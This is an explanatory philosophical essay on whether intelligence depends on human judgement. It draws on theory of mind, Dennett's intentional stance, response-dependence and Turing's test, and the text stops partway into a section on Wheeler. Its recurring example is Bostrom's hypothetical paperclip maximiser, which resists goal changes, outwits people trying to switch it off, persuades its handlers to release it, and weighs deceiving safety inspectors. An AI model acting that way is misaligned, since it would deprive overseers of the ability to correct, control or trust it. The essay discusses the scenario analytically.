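# Whether intelligence can be defined independently of human theory of mind, and whether goal-maximising agents count as intelligent

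## What it would mean for intelligence to depend on human judgement

Intelligence usually means whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine learn, reason and solve problems, but no definition of it is generally accepted. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, found little agreement on how to characterise it, either within or across psychology, neuroscience, artificial intelligence and philosophy. The disagreement is partly about which abilities to include and partly about what sort of thing intelligence is. It may be a property that things have or lack regardless of what anybody thinks of them, like mass, or it may be more like charm, which is hard to make sense of without somebody to be charmed. People judge intelligence with much the same mental abilities they use to work out what other people want and believe, and it is not obvious how much that tells us about what intelligence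 is.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that outplans every human and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Suppose one person calls this machine a superintelligence and another says that nothing so single-minded could be intelligent. What do they disagree about?

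A similar argument arose when the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated on a podcast whether the quest for true AI is a great existential risk. As Flint recounts in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell held that a machine which burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered that powerful systems could plausibly pursue goals that are good or bad for people. Flint concluded that Russell was using "intelligence" to mean flexible influence over the future, while Mitchell was using it to mean something like friendliness. Flint also thought it was not an unreasonable use of English to deny that a paperclip maximiser is "intelligent", however much power it has over matter.

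The disagreement may be only about a word. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish two meanings of "go round". He does go round it if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back.

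We can apply the same method to the paperclip machine by setting aside the word "intelligent" and asking both people what the machine will do. If both expect it to design better factories, outwit anyone who tries to switch it off and never stop pursuing paperclips, they disagree only about the word. If one of them expects it to realise eventually that paperclips are a silly thing to want, and to stop, they disagree about how the machine will behave, and events could prove one of them wrong. Flint's diagnosis may be a little hasty here, because understanding what people mean by an incomplete instruction is a skill that a machine could have without being friendly.

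Even a purely verbal dispute can matter. Chalmers gives the example of "torture", since a community's decision about which acts count as torture changes how it treats them. The two people might also agree on every prediction but disagree about whether intelligence is a property of the machine or of the people looking at it.

### Theory of mind, in the judge and in the thing judged

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind". An individual has one if it attributes mental states, such as wanting, believing or pretending, to itself and others. Premack and Woodruff called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because it can be used to predict what others will do.

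They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to get bananas that were out of reach. They froze the last five seconds and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution such as stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials and made all three errors on one problem, in which the man had to take heavy blocks off a box before he could move it. In a later series, Sarah chose between a good outcome and a bad one, often a mishap. She chose the good outcome in all eight trials when the actor was her favourite trainer, but in only two of eight when he was a man she showed no affection for. This is evidence against the idea that she was simply picking what she would do in the actor's place.

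These results support the claim that Sarah attributed purposes. They are much weaker evidence that she attributed beliefs, which Premack and Woodruff suspected apes would find harder. Discover Wildlife later reported an experiment in which apes who had learned from their own experience that a barrier was see-through expected an actor to behave as though he had seen through it.

Premack and Woodruff distinguished between the ape as a physicist and the ape as a psychologist. Fifty years earlier, Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees had used whatever was in the cage to reach inaccessible fruit, which takes a grasp of objects. Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee, Sarah, had to work out what somebody else was trying to do. An animal could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. So people who ask whether intelligence depends on theory of mind are often confusing two questions. One is whether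 a judge needs theory of mind to recognise intelligence, and the other is whether the thing being judged needs it to be intelligent.

Human judges will almost certainly use theory of mind when they assess intelligence. Premack and Woodruff thought that adults everywhere read purposes into what they see, and that only special training teaches anyone to describe a man under a bunch of bananas as merely jumping and extending his arm. Turing's test relies on an ordinary judge of this kind to question a hidden machine. But Premack and Woodruff also warned that a belief is not valid just because it comes naturally. Knowing how a judge reaches a verdict therefore doesn't tell us what would make it correct.

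People who judge a machine intelligent have theory of mind, but the machine itself may not. A machine could design bridges no engineer could design without representing what anybody thinks, and whether to call it intelligent is open to argument. The paperclip machine, by contrast, would have theory of mind. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, and he thought such a machine might persuade its handlers to release it. Anyone who denies that the paperclip machine is intelligent therefore needs a reason other than a lack of theory of mind, because it would understand other minds very well, even if it used that understanding only to make paperclips.

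### Four ways of depending on human minds

The claim that intelligence depends on human minds could mean that the concept arose from social life, or that humans detect intelligence only by inferring mental states. It could also mean that human responses determine what counts as intelligent, or that calling something intelligent is partly praise. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

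The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, come close to making all of these claims. On their account, "intelligence" is a label for a jumble of traits that helped our ancestors thrive, and people evolved to spot those traits in one another because their lives depended on it. They say people apply the label when a solution surprises them. They add that intelligence, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder, and that the label picks out characteristics people value.

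One of Desmond and Haslam's own examples counts against the idea that intelligence depends on human judgement. Spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a complicated route to their prey and keep to it when the prey is out of sight. People found this astonishing, but as Desmond and Haslam observe, the discovery changed nothing about what the spiders had been doing. Surprise may explain when people use the word "intelligent", but the spiders were planning routes before anyone was surprised. Desmond and Haslam could answer that the planning is real and that only the habit of grouping it with counting, tool use and speech under one name is human. That is a fair answer about how people put the concept together, but it still leaves the spiders' planning independent of observers.

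Even if intelligence evolved for social life, its definition need not refer to other minds. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, argued that the higher primates need their creative intellect chiefly for dealing with one another, and that Robinson Crusoe's real difficulties began when Man Friday arrived. Yet his working definition is that an animal displays intelligence when it modifies its behaviour on the basis of valid inference from evidence. Crusoe could meet that definition alone on his island, because it doesn't require other minds.

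Poison is a useful comparison. Imagine a people with no chemistry who coined the word after some deaths at a feast. Their concept has a social origin, and their only test for poison is to watch the faces of those who have eaten. Yet the mushroom was poisonous before anyone ate it, and it would kill a village that ate it even if everyone there agreed it was safe. Whether something is poisonous depends partly on the eater's body, since what kills a person may feed a slug, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Calling something poisonous also doesn't praise it.

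Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, traces the term "response-dependent" to the philosopher Mark Johnston, who introduced it in 1989 for concepts like red, where a thing is red if, and only if, it would look red under normal conditions. The response has to be a cognitive impression, a way the thing looks or seems, so "poisonous" is not a response-dependent concept just because poisonous things cause stomach cramps. It must also be possible to say what the normal conditions are without defining them as whichever conditions produce the right answer.

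For intelligence the pattern would run roughly as follows:

If conditions are good: x is intelligent ↔ the judge judges that x is intelligent.

Both sides could accept this line. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains why, following the philosopher Crispin Wright. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly the pious acts, but disagree about whether the gods love those acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. Likewise, someone who thinks intelligence doesn't depend on observers can say that good judges detect it, while an opponent can say that their judgement is what makes a thing intelligent.

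Wright decides such cases by contrasting colour with shape. An attentive person with normal eyesight in good light can settle what colour a thing is, and no higher authority can overrule them. People can also judge by eye whether something is square, but measuring it with a ruler can show that they are wrong. We know from experience, not from the concept of a square, that eyes and rulers mostly agree. Whether intelligence depends on human judgement therefore depends largely on whether anything could correct our judgements of it as a ruler corrects our judgements of shape. Defenders of the response-dependent view must also specify who the qualified judges are, and how long they must watch, without implicitly defining them as "people who are right about intelligence".

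Intelligence would still be real if it were response-dependent. Pettit favours a version of response-dependence in which "red" may name an ordinary physical property of surfaces, and human responses explain only why the word came to name that property. The redness of a tomato can still cause it to look red.

Calling a thing "beautiful" commends it, but calling it "red" doesn't, so a concept like "red" can depend on human responses without evaluating anything. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) surveys concepts such as "courageous" and "cruel", which philosophers call thick because applying them involves both evaluation and substantial description. For example, "courageous" praises a soldier, but whether he stood his ground doesn't depend on what his admirers think. Humphrey suspected something similar of intelligence, and noted that its definitions tend to use words like "ability"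 and "skill", which already sound like advantages.

If intelligence is like poison, at least one of the two people judging the paperclip machine is wrong, and both may be using unreliable tests. If it is like red, someone has to say whose responses count, and a dispute between two fully qualified judges may have no answer. If calling something intelligent is partly praise, the second person may accept that the machine does everything claimed for it and still decline to praise it.

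### Three kinds of definition

Someone who wants to end the argument will probably offer a definition, and much then depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates the main difference with gold. A lexicographer defines "gold" by reporting how people use the word, while a chemist investigates the substance and says what it is. John Locke similarly distinguished the idea attached to the name, of something yellow, heavy and malleable, from the real essence, the hidden constitution on which those qualities depend. An author can also stipulate a definition, assigning a meaning without promising that it matches earlier use.

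A report of how people use a word is wrong if ordinary speakers don't use it that way. An account of what something is can be refuted only by studying that thing. A stipulation can't be refuted, but it may be useless, or may mislead readers who forget that it is a stipulation.

Flint's remark about the English word is a report of usage. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works as a stipulation, so a paperclip-maker that meets it is a superintelligence without further argument. But the stipulation doesn't establish what intelligence is, and it gives the second person no reason to change how they talk. Coelho Mollo's aim is nearer to the chemist's, since he wants a behavioural characterisation that the various sciences of intelligence could share. In practice, many definitions are mixtures. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for a definition that respects some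 central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. An explication should be judged by whether it keeps the uses that matter for the purpose, and people with different purposes may well disagree about that.

### What a goal-maximising agent does

The paperclip machine itself is easy to describe without the word "intelligent". It is a goal-maximising agent: it chooses whatever action it expects to score highest on one fixed measure of outcomes. The usual form of the rule comes from expected utility theory, whose slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To find an act's expected utility, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that act, and add up the results:

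EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Let U be the number of paperclips. Suppose the machine can leave its old factory running, which yields 1,000 clips for certain, or rebuild it, with a 60 per cent chance of 3,000 clips and a 40 per cent chance of 100. The expected value of U from rebuilding is 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 1,840, so the machine rebuilds. If rebuilding would also flood an inhabited valley, the expected value is still 1,840, because U counts only clips.

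A third option, in which engineers convert the machine to making staples, scores zero. Bostrom argues that such a machine would guard its goal because it would judge any change of goal by the goal it has now, and by that measure the change is nearly always a loss. He calls the paperclip goal a final goal, meaning one the agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the name "orthogonality thesis" to the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

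The formula does not include theory of mind, but a machine may need it to estimate the probabilities. Suppose the 60 per cent is the machine's estimate of the chance that safety inspectors will believe its account of what the new factory is for. If the true chance is only 20 per cent, rebuilding scores 0.2 × 3,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 680. The old factory is then the better choice, and a machine that rebuilt because it misjudged the inspectors would end up, on average, with fewer paperclips.

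## How people come to judge that something is intelligent

While the machine at the paperclip factory has to estimate what the inspectors will believe, they have to work out what it is trying to do. Suppose it buys a disused railway line. The inspectors know that it wants paperclips, so they look for a way a railway could lead to more of them. They guess that the machine expects a steel shortage and wants its own route to a scrapyard. The shortage comes, and the factory keeps running. None of the inspectors would have thought of buying the railway, and one of them remarks how intelligent the machine is.

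To judge whether something is intelligent, people start from its behaviour. They infer a goal, then beliefs that would make the behaviour sensible, and compare the outcome with what they could have predicted before reaching a verdict. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the middle steps, inferring a goal and beliefs, the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) presents it as a method of prediction. An observer decides to treat a thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

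Beliefs are mostly easy to attribute. Dennett's rule is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which is why few people believe a man who says he didn't know a gun was loaded after he watched somebody load it. The usual starting list of desires includes survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, along with whatever the agent would think a good means to them. Anyone who relied on that list would misread the paperclip machine, which seeks its own survival only in order to make paperclips.

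A physicist can also predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, and anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as designed. The intentional stance is useful when those methods would take too long or nobody knows the design. Dennett says it works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. It also works on chess computers, and even a little on clams and thermostats.

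Dennett's procedure lets an observer predict what an agent will do, but not judge whether it is intelligent. Even a chess beginner has beliefs and desires, so the observer also needs some standard of how well a player is doing to call her clever.

### A film of two triangles and a disc

People will take the intentional stance towards pieces of cardboard. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap for a door. The large triangle hits the small one until it stops moving, then follows the disc into the rectangle. The small triangle opens the flap, the disc comes out, and they shut the large triangle in. It eventually gets out, chases them round the rectangle twice and, once they have gone, breaks the walls.

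Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described living things, usually people but in two cases birds. The exception wrote about a solid triangle entering a rectangle, and even she called the triangle "he" towards the end.

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and asked what kind of person each shape was. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar. Thirteen called the small triangle clever, crafty or the like, five said much the same of the disc, and three called the large triangle stupid. Heider and Simmel traced the description "stupid" to the scene at the flap, where viewers thought the smaller shapes had fooled the large one. Viewers had to see the flap as a trap before they could see closing it as clever.

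A third group of 44 watched the same film backwards. All but two again saw the cardboard shapes as people, but their stories varied much more. One viewer thought the large triangle was mean but clever, because it had built a house and was showing it to the others. Another thought it was a good businessman.

Only the first group's responses show what people do unprompted, because Heider and Simmel had told the others to look for persons. Viewers were also far from unanimous in using the word "clever". Still, the experiment is good evidence that people readily attribute goals and beliefs, and that how intelligent they think something is depends on the goals and beliefs they have attributed to it. It is much weaker evidence about whether such judgements are ever right, a question Heider and Simmel deliberately set aside because they wanted to know which features of the display produced which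 interpretation. The viewers who saw a plan to trap the large triangle were not entirely mistaken, because the scene had been planned, but by the people who made it rather than by the small triangle.

### Surprise and the AI effect

Desmond and Haslam think people judge something to be intelligent when its success surprises them, so the standard is the observer's own expectations. On their account, the brain keeps a model of the world and ignores most of what fits it, so a success that doesn't fit stands out. An early hominin relying on its body alone stood little chance against a leopard, so it helped to notice how a neighbour had survived one and copy the trick, or at least stay close to the neighbour.

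This is compatible with Dennett's procedure, even though that procedure works when behaviour is predictable, if the observer can predict the end but not the means. Someone watching a grandmaster play a novice can be sure who will win but unable to guess the next move. If she didn't know what either player was trying to do, no move would strike her as brilliant.

Surprise probably explains what catches people's attention better than it explains what they judge to be intelligent. A surgeon whose operations have gone well for thirty years doesn't surprise her colleagues, but they don't think she is any less intelligent.

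Desmond and Haslam's account explains some inconsistencies in how people judge intelligence. California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on themselves, which disguises their scent from snakes. People find this clever, but not when the same squirrel freezes in front of a car. Both behaviours are inherited defences that usually keep the squirrel alive, since freezing protects it from predators that are sensitive to movement. Desmond and Haslam write that "we hallucinate intelligence", concluding that the difference lies in the observer.

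The squirrel's behaviour in the road may instead show the observer that her first judgment was wrong. If she thought the squirrel had worked out a disguise, she would expect it to work out something about cars as well. When it doesn't, she has reason to think the disguise was a fixed habit. Desmond and Haslam themselves call such cases "false positives", but a judgment can be false only if something other than the observer's reaction makes it false.

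People also take back the judgement that a machine is intelligent. Desmond and Haslam call this the AI effect and quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler's definition of intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet". Chess was widely seen as a mark of true intelligence until computers could beat grandmasters. Desmond and Haslam argue that once people can rely on a machine to succeed, its success stops surprising them and they put it down to mere mechanism. Turing had already remarked that behaviour stops looking intelligent once somebody has explained it.

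Desmond and Haslam compare this with volcanoes, whose eruptions people could easily attribute to moody gods until they learned to explain them. But people who explained eruptions were correcting a mistake, since there was never a god in the volcano, whereas a chess program still wins as many games after someone explains how it works.

Chess may also have lost its standing for a simpler reason. As Desmond and Haslam point out, human abilities tend to come together. Somebody who speaks a complex language can very likely plan dinner too, because speech is a sign of a human being and human beings are good at planning. Chess skill was fair evidence of wider ability as long as only people had it. Then machines appeared that played superb chess and could do nothing else. Anyone who had used chess as a test of wide ability now had good reason to drop it, whether or not the machines still surprised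 them. A machine that was good at many unrelated things but no longer surprised anyone would help to separate the two explanations. If people still refused to call it intelligent, Desmond and Haslam's explanation, which relies on surprise, would look better.

Learning how a machine works can also correct one part of an observer's judgement without changing the rest. Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, wandered around looking for soda cans and brought them back to where it had started. It appeared to plan routes and build maps, but did neither. It retained nothing for longer than three seconds, and the parts that generated its behaviour sent no messages to one another. The arm started to move when its sensors registered that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand it a can.

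Brooks wrote that "intelligence is in the eye of the observer", mainly meaning that observers can't find a robot's intelligence in any one component and have to look at how the whole robot behaves in its surroundings. His wording sounds like Desmond and Haslam's view, but his main point was different. Onlookers were right to think that the robot Herbert could find soda cans, but wrong if they thought it had a map.

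### What ordinary people mean by the word

If intelligence is a label for a bundle of traits, other societies may well group different traits under it. Sternberg and colleagues (1980), in *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for a train to list behaviour characteristic of intelligence. Researchers doing this kind of work look for factors, which are groups of traits that tend to go together in people's answers. According to the review *On Human Intelligence*, Sternberg and colleagues reported in 1981 that the ordinary American concept of intelligence had three factors: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence.

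Chinese studies have produced different results. One found factors that included intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement, while another found nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory. *On Human Intelligence* suggests that the researchers may have sampled different groups, used different methods or worked at different times. Older Chinese traditions also treated character as part of intelligence. According to *Human Abilities*, another review, the Confucian view emphasises benevolence and doing what is right, and the Taoist view emphasises humility.

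Grigorenko and colleagues (2001) found in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* that the Luo of rural Kenya describe intelligence mainly with four words. These appear to form two groups, one for social and emotional competence and the other for cognitive competence. In Zambia, the psychologist Robert Serpell found that the nearest Chewa word, *nzelu*, covers wisdom, cleverness and responsibility. By that standard, a quick-witted child whom nobody could trust with an errand would lack part of what the word means, as would the paperclip machine.

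Researchers can miss such differences if they start with their own list of abilities. Mpofu and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Human Abilities in Sub-Saharan African Settings*, argue that asking a community which qualities it prefers is likely to give more valid information than choosing the categories first and asking the community to confirm them.

All this supports Desmond and Haslam's claim that people decide which traits to group together, but it doesn't make the traits imaginary. Sternberg (2001), in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the villagers consider important for adapting to their environment. A test can determine whether a particular child has that knowledge, even though the villagers can decide whether it counts as intelligence.

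Psychologists distinguish implicit theories of intelligence, which are ordinary people's conceptions of it, from explicit theories. Sternberg explains that researchers who hold explicit theories disagree about what intelligence consists of but agree that the data should come from how people perform on tasks that require it.

### Whether there is anything else to judge

Desmond and Haslam claim that intelligence exists only relative to human expectations, which is more than this evidence shows. Their example of phlogiston, a substance people once thought burnable things contained, shows that having a word for something doesn't guarantee that it exists. But a word that people invented, such as "poison", can still name something that doesn't depend on human judgement.

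Desmond and Haslam's comparison with a rainbow supports their opponents at least as much as it supports them. They accept that rainbows exist, but only for someone looking at water droplets from the right angle with the sun behind them, and they add that culture helps decide where one colour ends and the next begins. A rainbow does depend on a point of view, but a camera in the same place would record it whatever anyone's opinion, and anyone who knew where the sun and the rain were could calculate where to stand to see it.

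Dennett takes a similar position on beliefs. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on earth and so have no need to treat people as believers. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order. If the Martians don't see that, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern that we can describe only from the intentional stance. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is a matter of fact.

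The Martians lose no particular prediction, because they can calculate them all. Anybody with weaker powers does lose predictions by refusing the stance. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact by asking how briefly one can describe some data. Take a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where each dot is black or white. Listing them one by one takes 900 bits, a bit being a single yes-or-no choice. If the dots form black and white bars, each ten dots wide, a short rule can replace most of the list. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits and nine dots break it. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the whole description takes

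50 + (9 × 10) = 140 bits

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone can think of it. Random dots have no such description. Where dots form bars, creatures with other senses or interests might overlook the bars and notice something else, but the bars would still be there. Heider and Simmel also relied on a shorter description when they summarised their own film in a few words such as "fight" and "chases", because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow.

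Dennett takes an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to one rule, based on their own state and how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could arrange about ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess. To predict its next move cell by cell, an observer would have to follow trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could look for the best move instead. She would have a prediction in minutes, though it might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break it.

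Dennett considers, on behalf of the philosopher Richard Rorty, the objection that people only seem to succeed at this kind of prediction because they all play the same game and encourage one another. He replies that astrology also has an intricate system of patterns and plenty of believers, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to other people.

A lectern fails Dennett's test. Crediting it with a desire to stay where it is yields a correct prediction, but adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that it would do nothing. Heider and Simmel's small triangle is a harder case. A viewer who thinks it is protecting the disc may well guess that it will open the flap, and that guess succeeds because a person arranged the scene. But the triangle was cardboard, and it would not have tried another way in if the flap had jammed.

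Dennett's position still leaves observers some choice in how they interpret someone. He describes two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well and treat their failures as noise, but they disagree on some important occasions, and each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. If neither can find anything in the other's successes that would improve his own account, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes. A third person could still interpret her wrongly.

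If patterns are real in this sense, the human origin of a concept may even count in its favour. Gładziejewski (2025) argues in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* that people learning about their surroundings can be understood as extracting real patterns from what their senses register. Desmond and Haslam's leopard story fits this well. An early hominin would have gained little from copying a neighbour who had merely been lucky, so the habit of noticing clever neighbours helped only if some of them really did have a better way of dealing with leopards.

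Dennett's argument concerns beliefs and desires, however, and intelligence takes more than having them. A novice and a grandmaster both want to win and have beliefs about the board. A spectator needs the intentional stance to see that they are playing chess at all, but she can find out who plays better just by counting the games each one wins. The count will be the same whether or not any of the moves surprised her.

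## How Turing's test makes a human the judge of intelligence

The mathematician Alan Turing also used chess to study intelligence, but he was less interested in who would win than in whether a player could tell if his opponent was a man or a machine. He raised this question in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Programmable computers were very scarce, so Turing used a "paper machine", a person with pencil and paper who chose moves by following a set of rules.

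Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, quotes Turing's instructions for a test using chess. Two men, A and C, are rather poor chess players, and a third, B, operates the paper machine. C plays against either A or the machine, which is in another room, and has to work out which it is. Turing had tried something similar, and wrote that C might find it quite difficult to tell. He said that playing a paper machine feels like "pitting one's wits against something alive".

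Turing described this experiment just after arguing that intelligence is an "emotional" concept. He wrote that our own "state of mind and training" affect how intelligent we consider a thing's behaviour as much as the thing's properties do. If we can explain and predict what it does, or see little plan behind it, we are unlikely to think it intelligent. One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not.

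Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, extended the game from chess to conversation. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion, and replaced it with a question about an imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator questions them in writing and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place and a human takes the woman's, and the interrogator has to say which is the machine.

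The machine does well if the interrogator decides wrongly at least as often as in the game with the man and the woman. If the man fools the interrogator in 30 rounds out of 100, a machine that does so in 30 passes and one that does so in only 25 fails. The machine has to imitate a human being as well as a man imitates a woman. It doesn't have to be indistinguishable from a human, which would mean about 50 mistakes in 100. Turing didn't specify how many rounds there should be.

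The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks it to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that did every sum instantly and correctly would soon reveal that it was not human.

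Turing changed the rules again in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury replaced the single interrogator, and the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, who should not be experts about machines. Each juror would judge quite a number of times, sometimes facing a real man. The jurors could ask anything, and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing refused to define thinking and suggested calling the machines that passed "Grade A" machines so as not to beg the question.

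### Why fooling a judge should matter

On the behaviourist reading of Turing, fooling somebody is relevant to thinking because being intelligent just is behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, and the game tests whether a machine does. The philosopher Ned Block summed up this conception of intelligence as a disposition to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. On this reading, Turing hid the players so that only relevant behaviour would count. He did not want to penalise a machine for being unable "to shine in beauty competitions".

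Proudfoot rejects the behaviourist reading. If Turing was interested only in behaviour, she asks, why did he include deception and a human competitor instead of simply giving the machine a series of tasks? Fooling the interrogator is poor evidence of how well a machine behaves, because the interrogator may be gullible or the programmer lucky.

A behaviourist can justify some of these features of the test. A game of this kind needs some pretence, because a machine that answered every question honestly would have to admit to being a machine and would lose however well it could converse. The human competitor gives the judge something to compare the machine with. Keeping experts off the jury is harder to justify on behaviourist grounds, since they would presumably be better at spotting faults in the machine's behaviour.

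The philosopher James Moor thinks the test provides inductive evidence that a machine thinks. We believe other people think because this is part of our best explanation of what they do, and the explanation refers to processes inside them. Moor sees no reason why we couldn't learn in the same way that a computer thinks. If a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have good grounds for believing it thought, although its later failures could change our minds. On this view, hiding the players has much the same purpose as blinding in a medical trial, and the deception makes the test more demanding. But the non-expert judge is a puzzle for Moor as well, because somebody who understood machines ought to be better at weighing the evidence.

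Newman said in 1952 that, as he understood the test, nobody could "go behind the scenes and criticise the method" by which a machine reached its answers. Proudfoot says that Turing agreed, and takes this as evidence that Turing wasn't trying to find out about inner processes. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, says only that Turing didn't object. In an earlier paper, *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot says that Moor's reading doesn't explain what intelligence is, beyond being some property that success in the game indicates. Moor might not mind, since a test can indicate a property without defining it, as a thermometer does with heat.

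### Proudfoot's criterion

Proudfoot thinks Turing meant that intelligence is a response-dependent concept, as many philosophers think red is, so that the judge's response helps to determine whether a machine is intelligent. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, gives a criterion for computers that amounts to this:

A computer x is intelligent if x appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted computer-imitates-human game, played in the actual world.

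Here x appears intelligent if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man does in the game with the woman. "Unrestricted" rules out a program that can only play chess. An average interrogator is one who isn't an expert on machines, and the words "in the actual world" exclude machines that are possible only in theory.

Under Turing's criterion, a computer that passes the test is intelligent. Turing accepted that a computer may also be intelligent if it fails. It might, for instance, think in a way too unlike ours to pass for human.

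This reading better explains why the judge should not be an expert. If people stop seeing intelligence once they know the rules a machine follows, then an expert is a poor subject for the experiment, just as someone in dark glasses is a poor judge of colour. Hiding the machine gives the interrogator suitable conditions for judging. Turing lets the machine deceive because he wants to see whether the interrogator will "imagine intelligence" in it. Proudfoot also explains why the interrogator should question two players. People readily see human qualities in machines, but in the three-player game this tendency should affect both conversations equally. Interrogators are also suspicious because they find it embarrassing to mistake a machine for a person.

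Fooling the interrogator is not quite the same as appearing intelligent, however. An interrogator might recognise a machine at once by its faultless arithmetic and still think it brilliant. Another might mistake an evasive machine for a rather dull person. The first machine fails the test, which is no problem if passing is only a sufficient condition for intelligence, but the second passes without seeming intelligent. Proudfoot could reply that even dull people think, and that Turing didn't distinguish between testing for thinking and testing for intelligence.

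Turing's treatment of free will gives Proudfoot's reading some support. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything. Turing replied that if a machine did something interesting that its makers hadn't anticipated, he would be inclined to say that it had originated something. He was thinking of a machine that learned from a teacher who knew little about how it worked inside. Proudfoot concludes that the teacher's surprise helps to make the machine free, just as the interrogator's response helps to make it intelligent. Turing did not count every surprise, since some of his own came from careless calculations.

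The case for a response-dependent reading relies heavily on the word "regard". Turing wrote about how far we regard something as intelligent. Taken literally, this describes how people judge, and someone who thinks intelligence is as independent of us as mass could agree with it. Wheeler takes "regard" to mean "rightly regard", which he thinks is reasonable in context. The philosopher Peter Millican thinks instead that Turing was warning us against prejudice. Proudfoot objects that Turing would hardly have designed a test in which the judge is supposed to imagine intelligence if he thought doing so was a mistake. But someone worried about prejudice might also design a game in which nobody can see the players.

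Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, shows that Turing used the word for irrational objections to thinking machines, and also for the "pain" and "pleasure" signals with which he proposed to train them. We can't tell from either use what he meant by an emotional concept.

### Whether the judge has the last word

Even if Turing thought that intelligence was response-dependent, he may not have thought that the judge's verdict was final. Wheeler distinguishes two models of response-dependence. On the transparency model, having a property consists only in producing the right response in the right judges. Some philosophers hold this view of the property of being red.

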